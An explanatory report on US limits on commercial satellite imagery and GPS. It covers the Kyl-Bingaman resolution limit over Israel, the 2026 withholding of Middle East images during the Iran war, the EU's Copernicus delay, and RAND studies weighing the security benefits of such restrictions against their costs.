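Their dealings with American retailers showed how widely the industry misunderstood the law. One retailer at first refused to sell them Pléiades images of the area, then agreed after unspecified checks. Another said it could not sell Pléiades images sharper than 2 metres, but offered Kompsat-3A images of the same area, which were sharper still. American retailers do not need a NOAA licence to resell foreign images, so the limit did not apply to these images.

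### How regulators responded

The archaeologists emailed NOAA in March 2017 to ask about a review and got no reply. By August, two American licensees had also sent NOAA evidence of sharper foreign images, and a review was under way, according to ACCRES and *NOAA's Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs* (Dawkins, 2017), a presentation by the head of the licensing office. In May 2018, the University of Oxford's *Scientists call for 'open skies' imagery over Israel and Palestine* (2018) said NOAA staff had acknowledged that the new research was important to their review.

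That October, NOAA nevertheless kept the limit at 2 metres. It accepted that foreign satellites were taking sharper images, but its *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* (2018) argues that very few of those images were for sale. Customers had to apply for them, and the terms of sale often stopped customers from passing them on.

The point about passing images on is weak, because terms that restrict it may keep a picture off Google Earth but do not stop the buyer from studying it. American companies also charge different prices for viewing, downloading and publishing an image, as NPR's *The U.S. has special rules for satellites over one country* explains. The claim that little was for sale is harder to judge, because two foreign archives covered the whole of Israel, but their images were not necessarily for sale to everyone.

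NOAA did not publish its method. Al-Shabaka's *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel* says NOAA staff apparently conducted the review by trying to buy images, and calls the logic circular because the American restriction itself hindered them. EAMENA's *Endangered Archaeology in Gaza* similarly reports that NOAA made anonymous enquiries to retailers in the United States. These retailers could legally sell the foreign images, but some believed they could not. If this account is right, NOAA's findings partly reflected the retailers' caution rather than the foreign supply.

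### The survey of 2020

At a committee meeting in June 2019, Mimi Kirk of Al-Shabaka challenged the 2018 review, and officials acknowledged that there would be another in 2020. NOAA analyst Sarah Brothers presented its results on 25 June 2020. She counted 12 companies in 8 foreign countries that operated satellites sharper than 2 metres and sold the images (Brothers, 2020, *Kyl-Bingaman Update*). Another 13 countries had satellites for both military and civilian use, and about half of those countries sold some of the data.

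To find out whether images of Israel were on sale, NOAA contacted 16 satellite operators and resellers. Five sold images of Israel with a resolution sharper than 2 metres, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer or did not reply. NOAA obtained 12 sample images and had two independent analyses done of each one's resolution. The resolutions ranged from 4 metres to 0.4 metres, and all were within 10 centimetres of the advertised figure. According to SpaceNews, the head of the licensing office told the committee that NOAA did not buy any images because it received the samples free.

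NOAA did not count images from countries whose governments limit the resolution companies may sell. A foreign government could therefore help keep the American limit in place by restricting its own industry.

Brothers told the committee that resellers had made foreign images easier to obtain since 2018. EAMENA rejects this explanation because the relevant satellites had been in orbit since 2015 or earlier. Both may be partly right, since new resellers can sell images from old satellites. But only 5 of the 16 sellers offered the images, so a regulator applying the strict 2018 test could have justified keeping the limit. NOAA probably changed its approach as well as seeing the market change.

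The U.S. Department of Commerce published the new limit of 0.4 metres on 21 July 2020. It covered archived images as well as new ones, so companies could go back to old pictures of Israel and sell sharper versions. Each side of a pixel could now be a fifth as long, and the number of pixels in a given area rose by a factor of

(2.0 ÷ 0.4)² = 25

A car that had filled 2 pixels could now fill about 50.

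The old limit lasted about eight years after Airbus, a foreign company, began selling 0.5-metre images in 2012, which were sharper than it allowed. For 0.4-metre images, the delay was about five years, because Kompsat-3A did not launch until 2015.

The new figure may also have let American companies slightly surpass their foreign competitors. The sharpest sample that NOAA analysed was pansharpened, meaning that software had combined a sharp black-and-white image with a coarser colour one. NOAA did not name the satellite, but Zerbini and Fradley had identified Kompsat-3A as the best foreign source, and its camera collects at 0.55 metres. An American satellite whose camera itself collects at 0.4 metres records almost twice as many pixels of the same area as Kompsat-3A.

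Congress had tied the limit to foreign supply, but growth in that supply was not enough to change the limit. NOAA began its review after licensees sent it evidence, and it changed the limit only after the archaeologists and their allies had disputed its first answer for nearly two years. How much they influenced the result is uncertain. NOAA did not mention their work publicly, and the Commerce Department was rewriting its general licensing rules around foreign availability at the same time. Those rules took effect the day before the new limit for Israel was published.

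### Israel's objection

Amnon Harari, the head of space programmes at Israel's Defence Ministry, said he did not think the Americans had consulted Israel, and he thought they wanted to help their own companies compete. "It's always preferable to be seen blurred, rather than precisely," he told Israeli radio, according to Israel Hayom's *'High-res satellite images could help Hezbollah, Hamas target Israel'*. Israel feared that Hezbollah and Hamas could use commercial images to plan rocket strikes on military and civilian sites.

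Atkins (2018) had noted in *Israel could soon be 'unblurred' on Google Earth* that Israel's main military opponents already had their own satellite images, so the change would matter more for armed groups that relied on public sources. Al-Shabaka calls the restriction pointless because Israel itself publishes free high-resolution images of the territory it controls. However, Israel can choose what to leave out of the images it publishes.

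### Which territory the limit covers

The amendment mentions only Israel, but American regulators also applied it to Gaza, the West Bank and the Golan Heights. Zerbini and Fradley say the Palestinian territories were included because no American government had recognised a Palestinian state. This is more convincing as a political explanation than as a reading of the amendment, since refusing to recognise a Palestinian state does not make Gaza part of Israel.

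Google seems to have applied the limit differently. It used an Airbus image from November 2013 that covered both sides of the boundary between Israel and the West Bank. Google Earth showed most of the Israeli side blurred and about 175 square kilometres of the West Bank sharp. The archaeologists suggest that Google read the law literally, but the company has not explained its choice.

The limit can also affect neighbouring countries. Joe Morrison, an executive at the radar company Umbra, told the trade publication Payload in October 2023 that if even a corner of an image included Israel, the company applied the limit to the whole scene, including any part showing Gaza, Lebanon or Egypt. He saw "absolutely no upside" in testing the rule. The limit covers every kind of sensor, so Umbra could sell radar images at 16 centimetres in most of the world but no sharper than 40 centimetres over Israel.

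### Effects on archaeology and on reporting from Gaza

Archaeologists could use 2-metre images to find new buildings and farmland, but not looters' pits. Zerbini and Fradley compared two images of the same site in the West Bank, taken less than three months apart in 2013. DigitalGlobe's reduced-resolution image showed a blur, while the Airbus image showed rows of circular pits. In 2016 EAMENA received British funding to train Palestinian archaeologists and colleagues from five other countries in its methods. Fradley writes that the images of the Palestinian territories were of very limited use for this work, while trainees from Jordan and Tunisia could study their own countries at about 0.5 metres.

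The amendment also kept old spy photographs secret. At least 100 pictures of Israel from the KH-7 satellites, which flew from 1963 to 1967, were still classified when the archaeologists published their study. The best KH-7 images have a resolution of 0.6 metres. Foreign companies now sell sharper images, so the amendment should no longer prevent the release of the KH-7 pictures, although the government may have other reasons to withhold them.

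The same lack of detail hampered people who monitored conflict and construction. Human Rights Watch could not use high-resolution images in its reports on Gaza, most likely because of the limit. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, told Atkins that sharper images could help investigators trace rocket or artillery fire from the shape of the craters. Hagit Ofran of Peace Now, an Israeli group that tracks settlements, said it was hard to tell a new house from a chicken coop in a poor image.

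By the time war began in Gaza in October 2023, resolution was a smaller obstacle. The imagery analyst Matt Korda told NPR that 0.4 metres was enough to make out events on the ground in some detail. Jeffrey Lewis, another analyst, said that high-resolution images of Gaza were about as available as before the war. The main change he saw was that the American company Planet was putting its sharpest new images of Gaza in a folder for the media instead of its general catalogue. By 2026 access had become a much larger problem, as the Trump administration pressed companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones in the Middle East, according to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026).

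The old limit also left a gap in the historical record. EAMENA counted 93 high-resolution images of the old city of Sana'a, in Yemen, in Google Earth's archive since 2004. For Gaza City it found 12 images. Only 4 were high-resolution, and those 4 were all added after the 2020 change. EAMENA thinks Google had little reason to keep adding blurred pictures. But the limit can't fully explain the gap, because updates remained rare after 2020. Researchers who want to compare Gaza before and after the war therefore have few free images.

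### Whether the limit has moved since 2020

The Commerce Department promised in 2020 to review the limit routinely and invited the public to send evidence of images sharper than 0.4 metres. EAMENA reports that Airbus's Pléiades Neo satellites photograph Israel and the Palestinian territories at 0.3 metres. It also wrote, around the end of 2023, that NOAA was unwilling to reconsider the limit. No newer finding appears to have replaced the one from 2020.

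NOAA counted Pléiades Neo images as openly on sale when it sorted licences into tiers in mid-2023, but the amendment's limit depends on whether images of Israel in particular are on sale. In October 2023, Morrison described a foreign 30-centimetre image of Israel as hypothetical, and said that American companies could ask NOAA for a new limit if one appeared. A 30-centimetre limit would let them sell images with almost 80 percent more pixels for the same area than the existing limit allows.

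## How can the government withhold images without a resolution limit?

By 2026 American companies could sell images of Israel with pixels as small as 0.4 metres, and images of most other places as sharp as their satellites could take. One of these companies, Planet Labs in San Francisco, photographs most of the Earth's land every day. But in April that year it stopped its regular supply of new images of Iran and the surrounding region, whatever their resolution, because the US government had asked it to.

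The government can keep images of a place from customers in four ways. It can ask a company to withhold them, order a licensed company to do so, buy all the images itself, or suspend an account it pays for.

### An order under the licence

Of the four methods, only shutter control legally compels a company to withhold images. Such an order is officially called a limited-operations directive, the term used in *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026), a legal analysis on Articles of War, a West Point blog about the law of war. As of May 2026, the government had never formally issued one, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), a detailed Columbia Journalism Review account of that year's restrictions. Later reports also describe requests rather than orders.

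The licensing rules of 2020 help explain why. Only companies in the second and third tiers must obey an order, and most licences are in the first. The rules also limit any restriction to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary", as CJR notes. An official who issues an order, unlike one who makes a request, therefore has to choose an area and a period and be ready to defend both.

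An order does have a legal advantage for the government. The First Amendment makes it very hard for officials to stop a newspaper from publishing a picture it already has. Shutter control binds the satellite company instead, so the newspaper never gets the picture. CJR considers the power largely safe from a First Amendment challenge for this reason, but courts have had no order to rule on.

### Buying every image

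On 7 October 2001, the day American air strikes on Afghanistan began, the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (now the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency) signed an exclusive contract with Space Imaging, the owner of IKONOS. The contract gave the agency sole rights to every image IKONOS had taken of Afghanistan since 11 September. Space Imaging's director of government affairs called it "a wonderful business transaction". The initial coverage cost just over $1.9 million, according to the satellite-tracking website KeepTrack.

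The deal kept the pictures from journalists and aid groups as effectively as an order would have, and the company had no reason to object. It worked because IKONOS was the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at 1 metre. With several sellers, the government would have to pay all of them, and people could still buy images from any company that refused. By 2026 Planet alone had more than 200 satellites, and companies in Europe and Asia were selling images of the same places.

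### Suspending an account

In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to images from Maxar, the American company now called Vantor. The images were unclassified, and Ukraine got them through a platform that the US government paid for. The suspension followed President Trump's decision to pause intelligence and aid to Ukraine.

This method denies images to only one user. Others could still buy pictures of Ukraine, and Ukraine could look for another supplier if it could pay. The government also had a different purpose, which was to pressure a partner rather than hide anything from an enemy. Less than a year earlier, in May 2024, Ukraine had announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its own territory because it feared Russia would exploit them.

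After the suspension, Vantor and similar companies saw more interest from governments that wanted satellites and data of their own, CJR reports.

### Asking a company that wants the government's business

The government can ask a company to withhold images without any legal power to compel it, if the company is willing to agree. The US government is the American imaging companies' largest customer, so they take its requests seriously. The open-source analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs made this point in a New York Times opinion piece of 11 November 2026, which the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi summarised in *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

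Government contracts have mattered to the industry since GeoEye's time. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office awarded contracts to BlackSky, Maxar and Planet in what it described as its largest commercial imagery effort. Defence and intelligence work is now the fastest-growing part of Planet's business, growing by more than 50 percent in 2025.

None of this proves that Planet agreed in 2026 because it feared for its contracts. The company gave a security reason, and it had started delaying images a month before it disclosed a government request. Planet and Maxar had also limited or delayed images of the area around Gaza after the war there began in October 2023. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that the 2026 limits were "business as usual", except that the public now knew about them. But limits of this size and length were new.

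### How Planet withdrew its images

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at US bases in the Gulf states. At first the satellite companies publicised their images. The day after the war began, Planet emailed journalists a "first batch" of pictures of areas hit by air strikes, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*.

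The images soon showed American losses and mistakes as well. On 2 March CNN published a picture of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given details of the attack. In the following days several news organisations used satellite images to show that the United States had probably carried out a strike that killed 175 people at an Iranian elementary school. The Pentagon initially disputed this.

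Planet began to restrict its images on 6 March.

| Date in 2026 | Planet's rule | Area | Newest image an ordinary customer could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 96-hour delay | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones | 4 days old |
| 11 March | 14-day delay | The same, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases | 14 days old |
| 4 April | Indefinite withholding | Iran and the conflict region | From about 8 March |
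| Early July | Access partly restored | Unclear | Unclear |

Planet said it had decided on the delays after discussions with experts inside and outside the government, to keep adversaries from using its images against allied personnel and civilians. In the April email to customers, however, it said the US government had asked all imagery providers to withhold images of the region voluntarily and indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, that Planet expected the policy to last until the conflict ended. Until then, it would release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

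The April rule also applied retroactively to images taken since 9 March. Under the 14-day delay, Planet should by 4 April have released everything it had taken up to 21 March. If it did, the new rule withdrew nearly two weeks of images that customers could already see, the oldest of them 26 days old.

Planet had said that the request went to all providers, but Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. Vantor has for years reserved the right to tighten access during conflicts, and said it was applying that policy to parts of the Middle East. The policy lets it limit who may order new pictures, or buy old ones, of areas where the US military and its allies are operating or where adversaries are attacking. Both companies' statements could be true if officials saw no need to ask a company that had already acted. The Pentagon and the National Reconnaissance Office have declined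 to answer questions about the requests.

Vantor's limits hid more of the American side than the Iranian side. Early in the war, the company released some high-resolution images to the media at large, mostly of damage to Iranian sites. CJR found that Vantor's occasional releases of images from the Gulf, where the American bases are, stopped within days of an early March blog post in which the company praised the openness that satellite images bring.

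### From July to December

On 5 July, the satellite trade publication SatNews reported in *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery. Two days later, the United States resumed its attacks on Iran. It is unclear whether Planet then tightened its rules again.

Later evidence suggests that access was partial. Militarnyi reports that Planet had partially restored access by the time Ballinger and Toombs were writing, and that researchers' access to high-resolution images of the region had been restricted for much of the year. A Planet photograph of a Saudi airport from 18 September also reached the press through Reuters and illustrates Abdel-Ghani's article of 12 November. This is weaker evidence, because Planet could have released the photograph under the case-by-case system of April.

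The most likely sequence is a near-total hold from April to early July, followed by a partial reopening that still left gaps in November. Although news reports from late November can give the impression that Planet had just imposed a second blackout, Militarnyi's article of 29 November retells the 11 November opinion piece, which looked back over the whole year. *Se si spengono i satelliti* (Columbro, 2026), an Italian column of 26 November, describes a shortage that began with the war. It also quotes an Economist journalist's complaint from 1 September that American pressure had slowed and sometimes limited the release of images.

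### The European delay

On 26 May American officials also asked the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, for a 24-hour delay on data from the Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellites. The EU's Copernicus programme gives away images from both. Sentinel-1 carries radar, which can detect ships, and Sentinel-2 takes ordinary daylight pictures.

The EU's member governments agreed seven weeks later, on 13 July. The Spanish text of their decision, the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), says the delay was necessary to keep other states and armed groups from using the images against the interests of the EU or its allies.

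The decision covered a much smaller area than some reports suggested. An annex lists the coordinates of five corners, which enclose roughly 105,000 square kilometres of open sea between Oman and Pakistan, an area slightly larger than Iceland. The nearest corner is about 400 kilometres from the Strait of Hormuz, and the area includes no land, so the delay did not cover Iran or any American base. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) had described the area as the Gulf region, where the strikes were taking place. *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data*, on the mapping industry website Geoawesome, had said that the EU had not published the exact boundary.

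A day's delay makes sense for open sea, because a ship moves. At 20 knots, or 37 kilometres per hour, it covers

37 × 24 = about 890 kilometres

in a day, nearly twice the width of the area. A day-old image would be nearly useless for attacking the ships of the American blockade. It would still be good evidence of where those ships had been. The delay did matter to users who follow events as they happen, because Copernicus had published Sentinel-1 data in under three hours on average for most of 2023.

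Geoawesome accepts the security argument for a short delay but criticises the measure for having no end date, no review date and no stated conditions for ending it. The European Commission had said only that the delay would last as long as necessary.

On 29 July the Council of the EU's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) declared the decision's publication null and void, without explanation. The reason may have been procedural. The official journal had printed the decision on 14 July, but a Council list gives its publication as a separate item dated 20 July. The correction doesn't mention the delay itself. An EU decision addressed to one body, here the Commission, can take effect without publication, so the delay may well have continued.

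### Whether Iran used American images

Officials worried that Iran would use commercial images to choose and aim at targets. As of May, there was no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, according to CJR. Some space specialists told Reuters that Iran could be getting commercial images indirectly, through other U.S. adversaries. The concern was still publicly unconfirmed in early December, when NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that officials and members of Congress feared Iran was using the images for precise strikes on American military sites.

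Secret intelligence may support the officials. If Iran bought images through intermediaries, there would probably be no public evidence of it. But the government has not made its case in public, and there is much better evidence that Iran had other suppliers.

One source was China, where MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, published images and analysis of American force movements during the war. On 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images to Iran. The Financial Times found that one of them had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024. Several news organisations also reported that Russia was giving Iran targeting data, and in September SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) reported Russian help with images.

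Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the Office of Space Commerce and lead author of the 2001 RAND study of the industry, said that after American companies stopped supplying images, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places.

Withholding images may have made Iran's work slower or more expensive, although Iran could still get images from foreign suppliers. Planet photographs most places daily, which no other commercial company does, and a substitute that is equally sharp but less frequent is worse for following aircraft or vehicles. MizarVision's products also appear to combine commercial images with public tracking data for ships and aircraft. If any of those images had come from American companies through resellers, the restrictions would have cut off a route by which American images reached Iran.

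### The damage that Iran photographed

The pictures Iran published are the clearest evidence of what it could see. On 6 May the Washington Post reported that the war had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment (217 and 11 respectively, according to CJR) at 15 American military sites.

The Post's reporters would normally have used recent images from American companies. Without those images, they started with 128 satellite images released by Iranian state-affiliated media and worked out the place each one showed. They then checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 pictures (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). They also compared the Iranian images with the latest sharp ones they could get from Planet.

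The check works because Iran does not control the European satellites. If an Iranian picture shows a burnt-out building, Sentinel-2 images from before and after the attack should show a change at the same spot. But Sentinel-2's sharpest pixels are 10 metres wide. A hangar measuring 30 by 60 metres fills 18 of them, enough to show that something happened to it. In an image with 0.5-metre pixels, it would fill 7,200, and a reporter could see which part of the roof had collapsed. It is therefore easier to expose a crude fake with Sentinel-2 than to confirm whether a small radar was damaged.

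The total is a minimum. Iran had a motive to publish its successes and leave out its misses, so the pictures cannot be used to measure how accurate its attacks were. The Iranian pictures also left out ten damaged or destroyed structures that the reporters found in older Planet images.

Evan Hill, one of the reporters, concluded that Iran had "actually quite good targeting of their own". The published pictures directly show only that Iran could inspect the results of its attacks. They don't show which images it used beforehand or whose satellites took them. But they weaken the case for the indefinite hold, because Iran already had the kind of damage information that the hold kept from the American public.

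### The security case and the press

Fresh images can help an attacker. Vantor's satellites can return to an important place 15 times a day and deliver a picture in as little as 15 minutes, which is fast enough to find aircraft on a runway before they leave. Images taken after an attack also help, because they show which targets need to be hit again.

A delay protects moving targets much better than fixed ones, and a few days are usually enough for moving ones. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told the Columbia Journalism Review that he welcomed Planet's openness about its restrictions and agreed that adversaries shouldn't be able to use commercial images for targeting. But he thought a two-week delay solved that problem and doubted that an indefinite hold added anything.

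Lair's argument omits damage assessment. An image of a wrecked radar station remains useful to an attacker until someone repairs the station, which could take months. This is the best reason for withholding images for more than two weeks. It applies to places that Iran had attacked or was likely to attack, but is hard to extend to Gaza and southern Lebanon, which the restrictions also covered. Planet's aim of protecting allied personnel might cover Israeli troops there, but the fear of Iranian attacks on American bases does not apply to either place.

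Lair guessed that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment. Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar who co-founded a nonprofit satellite venture, also suspected that it wanted to restrict the public's view of the war. Neither offered direct evidence of officials' motives. Their suspicions have some support, because commercial images had shown more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged and had contradicted what the Pentagon said about the school.

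Satellite images were unusually important in this war because there was little other independent evidence. Iran had blocked most Western media and nearly all communications, and Gulf governments were detaining people to suppress pictures of drone attacks. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike matter most, while the two sides are still disputing what happened. By that measure, even Planet's first delay of 96 hours was too long, since no new image would arrive until that period was over. A short delay can therefore satisfy the security argument and still seriously hinder the press.

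Reporters found substitutes, as Iran had. Some bought sharp images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, and others used resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. The New York Times used Copernicus images to show the destruction of towns in southern Lebanon, and Reuters used them to find a suspected oil spill near Iran's main export terminal. The investigative group Bellingcat mapped likely damage with Sentinel-1 radar data. A group of journalists investigating Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran modelled smoke and wind from weather-satellite data and matched the results with social media videos.

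These methods work best when a reporter already knows where to look. Planet's daily images of nearly everywhere had also let investigators discover events that nobody had reported and follow ships that hid their positions. Several reporters told CJR they would have pursued stories on damage and military deployments if they had still had the images.

### Gulf states look for their own satellites

The restrictions also affected countries on the American side. Kelevitch writes that Saudi Arabia discovered during the war that another country could switch off the images it relied on. On 7 August, Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement with Turkey and Pakistan, both of which operate military imaging satellites. Kelevitch connects the agreement to the satellites, but this is his interpretation, since the announcement did not mention them. He concedes that it does not easily explain why the neighbouring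 United Arab Emirates is not part of the agreement, as it already had five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, in full operation since June. Political rivalry seems to have mattered more than image quality.

The United States does not control the Emirates' satellites, but they are still subject to some foreign control. Finland's ICEYE helped build them, and Finland applies EU export rules. Pakistan relies on China to launch its satellites.

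In an earlier SpaceNews commentary, "Shutter control worked", Kelevitch argued that the events of 2026 should worry the imagery industry. The government had not strictly used shutter control, since it issued no order. Its request worked in that a major company complied for months, but it also gave customers a reason to buy elsewhere. Some experts told CJR that American companies could lose business permanently.

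### Proposals for formal rules

The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Militarnyi reports that Ballinger and Toombs warned this could give officials more control over the distribution of commercial images. If the plan required contracts to include a promise to withhold images, a company would agree in advance to do what Planet did voluntarily, and it could lose the contract if it refused.

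In the Articles of War analysis, Raoul Cardellini Leipertz also wants governments to stop leaving such decisions to companies, but he proposes using licence conditions, emergency powers to change a licence, or formal government orders instead, partly because the Outer Space Treaty already makes states responsible for supervising their companies. Under the American rules, an order would have to cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary. A contract could set any terms the two sides agreed on, but it would bind only companies that sell to the US government.

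## Did the restrictions protect anyone, and what did they cost?

Officials defended Selective Availability (SA), the resolution limits and the withholding of images in 2026 by arguing that an enemy could use better positions or pictures in an attack. RAND researchers examined versions of this claim for GPS in 1995 and for public maps and data in 2004. Both times they found that an attacker could get most of what was useful from the degraded signal or another source.

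### What missiles gained from GPS

In the 1995 study, Pace and colleagues estimated how accurately several ballistic missiles would land with and without GPS. The table gives the radius, in metres, within which half of the missiles would fall.

| Missile | No GPS | GPS with SA on | GPS with SA off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scud B, fired 300 km | 730 | About 580 | Almost the same |
| No Dong 1, fired 1,000 km | 1,850 | About 1,390 | Almost the same |
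| Hypothetical advanced missile, fired 600 km | 600 | 215 | 160 |

SA made almost no difference to the accuracy of the Scud, a Soviet design more than 40 years old, or of North Korea's No Dong. Their largest remaining errors came from imprecise engine shutdown and from wind and air density during descent, which a better GPS signal could not correct. GPS improved the hypothetical missile's accuracy far more, by 440 metres with SA off, but 385 metres of that improvement was available even with SA on.

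Cruise missiles gained more because they can correct their course all the way to the target. Without GPS, a missile relies on its own motion sensors, whose errors grow with time. With about the best sensors that a poorer country could legally buy in 1995, the error would exceed that of degraded GPS after roughly two minutes of flight. Even the degraded signal stopped this growth. The researchers therefore concluded that an attacker gained more from having GPS at all than from having it undegraded.

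The degraded signal was accurate enough for attacks on large fixed targets such as ports and airfields. SA could protect a small, strongly built target, because an attacker would need corrected GPS to have a good chance of destroying it. The study is inconsistent about small, lightly built targets. According to its discussion, a cruise missile would probably fail against them with SA on and succeed with it off, but according to its summary of findings, SA made little difference.

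A simple calculation supports the discussion. Suppose that a large conventional warhead destroys an ordinary building within 30 metres of where it lands. This figure is only an assumption, since the real one depends on the warhead and the building. If 95 percent of missiles land within 100 metres of the building, the bell-curve formula used earlier for the 1995 review gives a chance of success of

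1 − 0.05^((30/100)²) = about 24 percent

If 95 percent land within 20 metres, the chance is almost 100 percent. SA would therefore have made an attack on one building much less reliable, though not impossible.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows exactly where the building is. Pace and colleagues found that if the attacker's coordinates were wrong by 50 metres, a missile would pose little threat to a small target, even with very accurate navigation. Many important military targets also move. SA therefore mattered most against an enemy who had good maps and a capable cruise missile but no access to GPS corrections.

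### Whether SA would stop a capable enemy

The Pentagon's claim for SA was fairly narrow. According to the National Research Council, the Pentagon said SA stopped a potential enemy from "directly" obtaining 30-metre accuracy. An enemy could still obtain that accuracy indirectly, through differential GPS.

Pace and colleagues thought that hostile weapons using correction networks could appear within 12 to 18 months where such networks existed. They modelled how far correction signals would travel from 13 possible transmitter sites in Northeast Asia and found that a few stations could cover large areas, especially at night, when the upper atmosphere reflects the signals further. Some of these stations might be in neutral countries, where attacking them would widen the war, and some might support civilian navigation that people's lives depended on.

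The study concluded that the threat from hostile use of GPS was minor in 1995 but could grow. Likely enemies had tens of precision weapons, or at most a few hundred. By comparison, the United States fired 288 Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iraq in 1991, a small part of the precision weapons it used. Armies also need training and good communications to make full use of GPS, and nearly all the countries that had both were American allies. GPS could help an enemy kill Americans and hit fixed targets, but the researchers did not expect it to decide a regional war.

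They nevertheless advised against turning SA off immediately. They wanted the government to first consult other countries and demonstrate other ways of denying GPS to an enemy. What the government eventually did was closer to this than to the National Research Council's advice to turn SA off at once.

### Public maps and data after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, federal agencies removed some maps and geographic data from public websites in case terrorists used them. The agency that supplies maps to the US armed forces then commissioned *Mapping the Risks* (2004) from RAND to work out which data were sensitive.

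The researchers first imagined a range of attacks to determine what information an attacker would need. They then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and chose 629 datasets that seemed especially likely to contain sensitive details about important American locations. For comparison, they examined more than 300 sources outside the federal government, including companies, universities and local authorities.

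At most 37 of the 629 datasets (under 6 percent) seemed useful to an attacker. At most 6 (under 1 percent) seemed both useful and hard to replace from another source, and agencies had already removed these from public view. The researchers found no dataset that was essential to an attacker. Because they had looked for sensitive material, the percentages for all federal geographic data would probably be lower.

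Attackers had so many alternatives partly because they could choose among targets and methods. They could also visit many American sites or watch them from a distance. Information about a site's location was plentiful. Current details of its interior and security were much scarcer, and RAND advised officials to look most closely at public sources that contained such details.

The study tested government data about places in the United States, so it does not show whether limits on commercial images protected anyone abroad. An armed group can't easily walk around a foreign military base, so a satellite image may be its best view. The researchers also did not examine what an attacker might learn by combining several harmless datasets. They did conclude, however, that even medium-resolution data could meet an attacker's targeting needs. If so, a limit that removed only the finest detail would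 not have hindered an attacker much.

### Armed groups that used public images

Armed groups did use public images. In January 2007 the Daily Telegraph reported that British troops in Basra, in southern Iraq, had raided insurgents' homes and found printed Google Earth pictures of British bases, with details such as tents and parked vehicles visible. That October, a commander of the al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, a Palestinian armed group, told the Guardian that his fighters in Gaza used Google Earth to help choose targets in Israel for their rockets.

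The evidence from Basra is stronger than the Gaza commander's claim, because soldiers found the pictures themselves, and the commander had a reason to exaggerate his group's abilities. The Basra evidence shows that insurgents had studied the bases, but not that the images made their attacks more successful. People who lived nearby could also have told the insurgents a lot about the layout.

If the commander was telling the truth, the 2-metre limit on images of Israel had not prevented this use. The limit could hide what kind of vehicle stood in a car park, but a 2-metre image is sharp enough to find the car park, a large building or a town. The group's rockets were unguided, so much finer detail would not have made them more accurate.

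### Attacks that leave no record

None of this evidence can show how many attacks the restrictions prevented. An enemy who gives up a plan because the signal is too poor or the picture too blurred normally leaves no public trace. Governments also keep secret much of what they learn about failed plots.

The absence of attacks is hard to interpret. In 2000, White House staff noted that enemy weapons using GPS had not appeared as expected. Selective Availability may have discouraged countries from building them, or they may have lacked the money and skill, or preferred other weapons.

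There was also no comparison group for SA, because it covered the whole world and ended everywhere on the same night. Comparing the years before and after 2000 does not isolate its effect, because receivers also became cheaper and the United States went to war in Afghanistan and Iraq. For imagery, the stricter limit on images of Israel comes closest to a comparison, but Israel's enemies and defences differ from its neighbours' in too many ways, and from 2012 buyers could get sharper French images of the country.

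### How much of the value of GPS came from ending SA

The costs are somewhat easier to study, but the best-known figure measures the benefits of civilian GPS rather than the cost of restricting it. O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019), in *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, estimated that civilian GPS brought the American private sector about $1.4 trillion in benefits from 1984 to 2017. The research institute RTI International did the study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

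The researchers interviewed nearly 200 experts and polled surveyors and smartphone users. For each industry, they compared the actual benefits with those in an imagined United States that had no civilian GPS and kept using older technology, usually Loran, a navigation system that used radio transmitters on land. They counted no benefit where Loran or another alternative would have been good enough, so they put the benefit to shipping and finance at close to zero, although both industries use GPS heavily.

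| Industry | Benefit, 1984–2017 ($ billion) | What users mainly need |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 686.0 | Time, to about a microsecond |
| Vehicle fleets | 325.2 | Position, within 1 to 10 m |
| Phone apps and consumer devices | 215.7 | Position, for maps and local services |
| Surveying | 48.1 | Position, within 1 m |
| Offshore oil and gas | 45.9 | Position, within 0.1 to 0.2 m |
| Electricity | 15.7 | Time, to about a microsecond |
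| Mining | 12.4 | Position, within 1 to 10 m |
| Farming | 5.8 | Position, often within 1 m |

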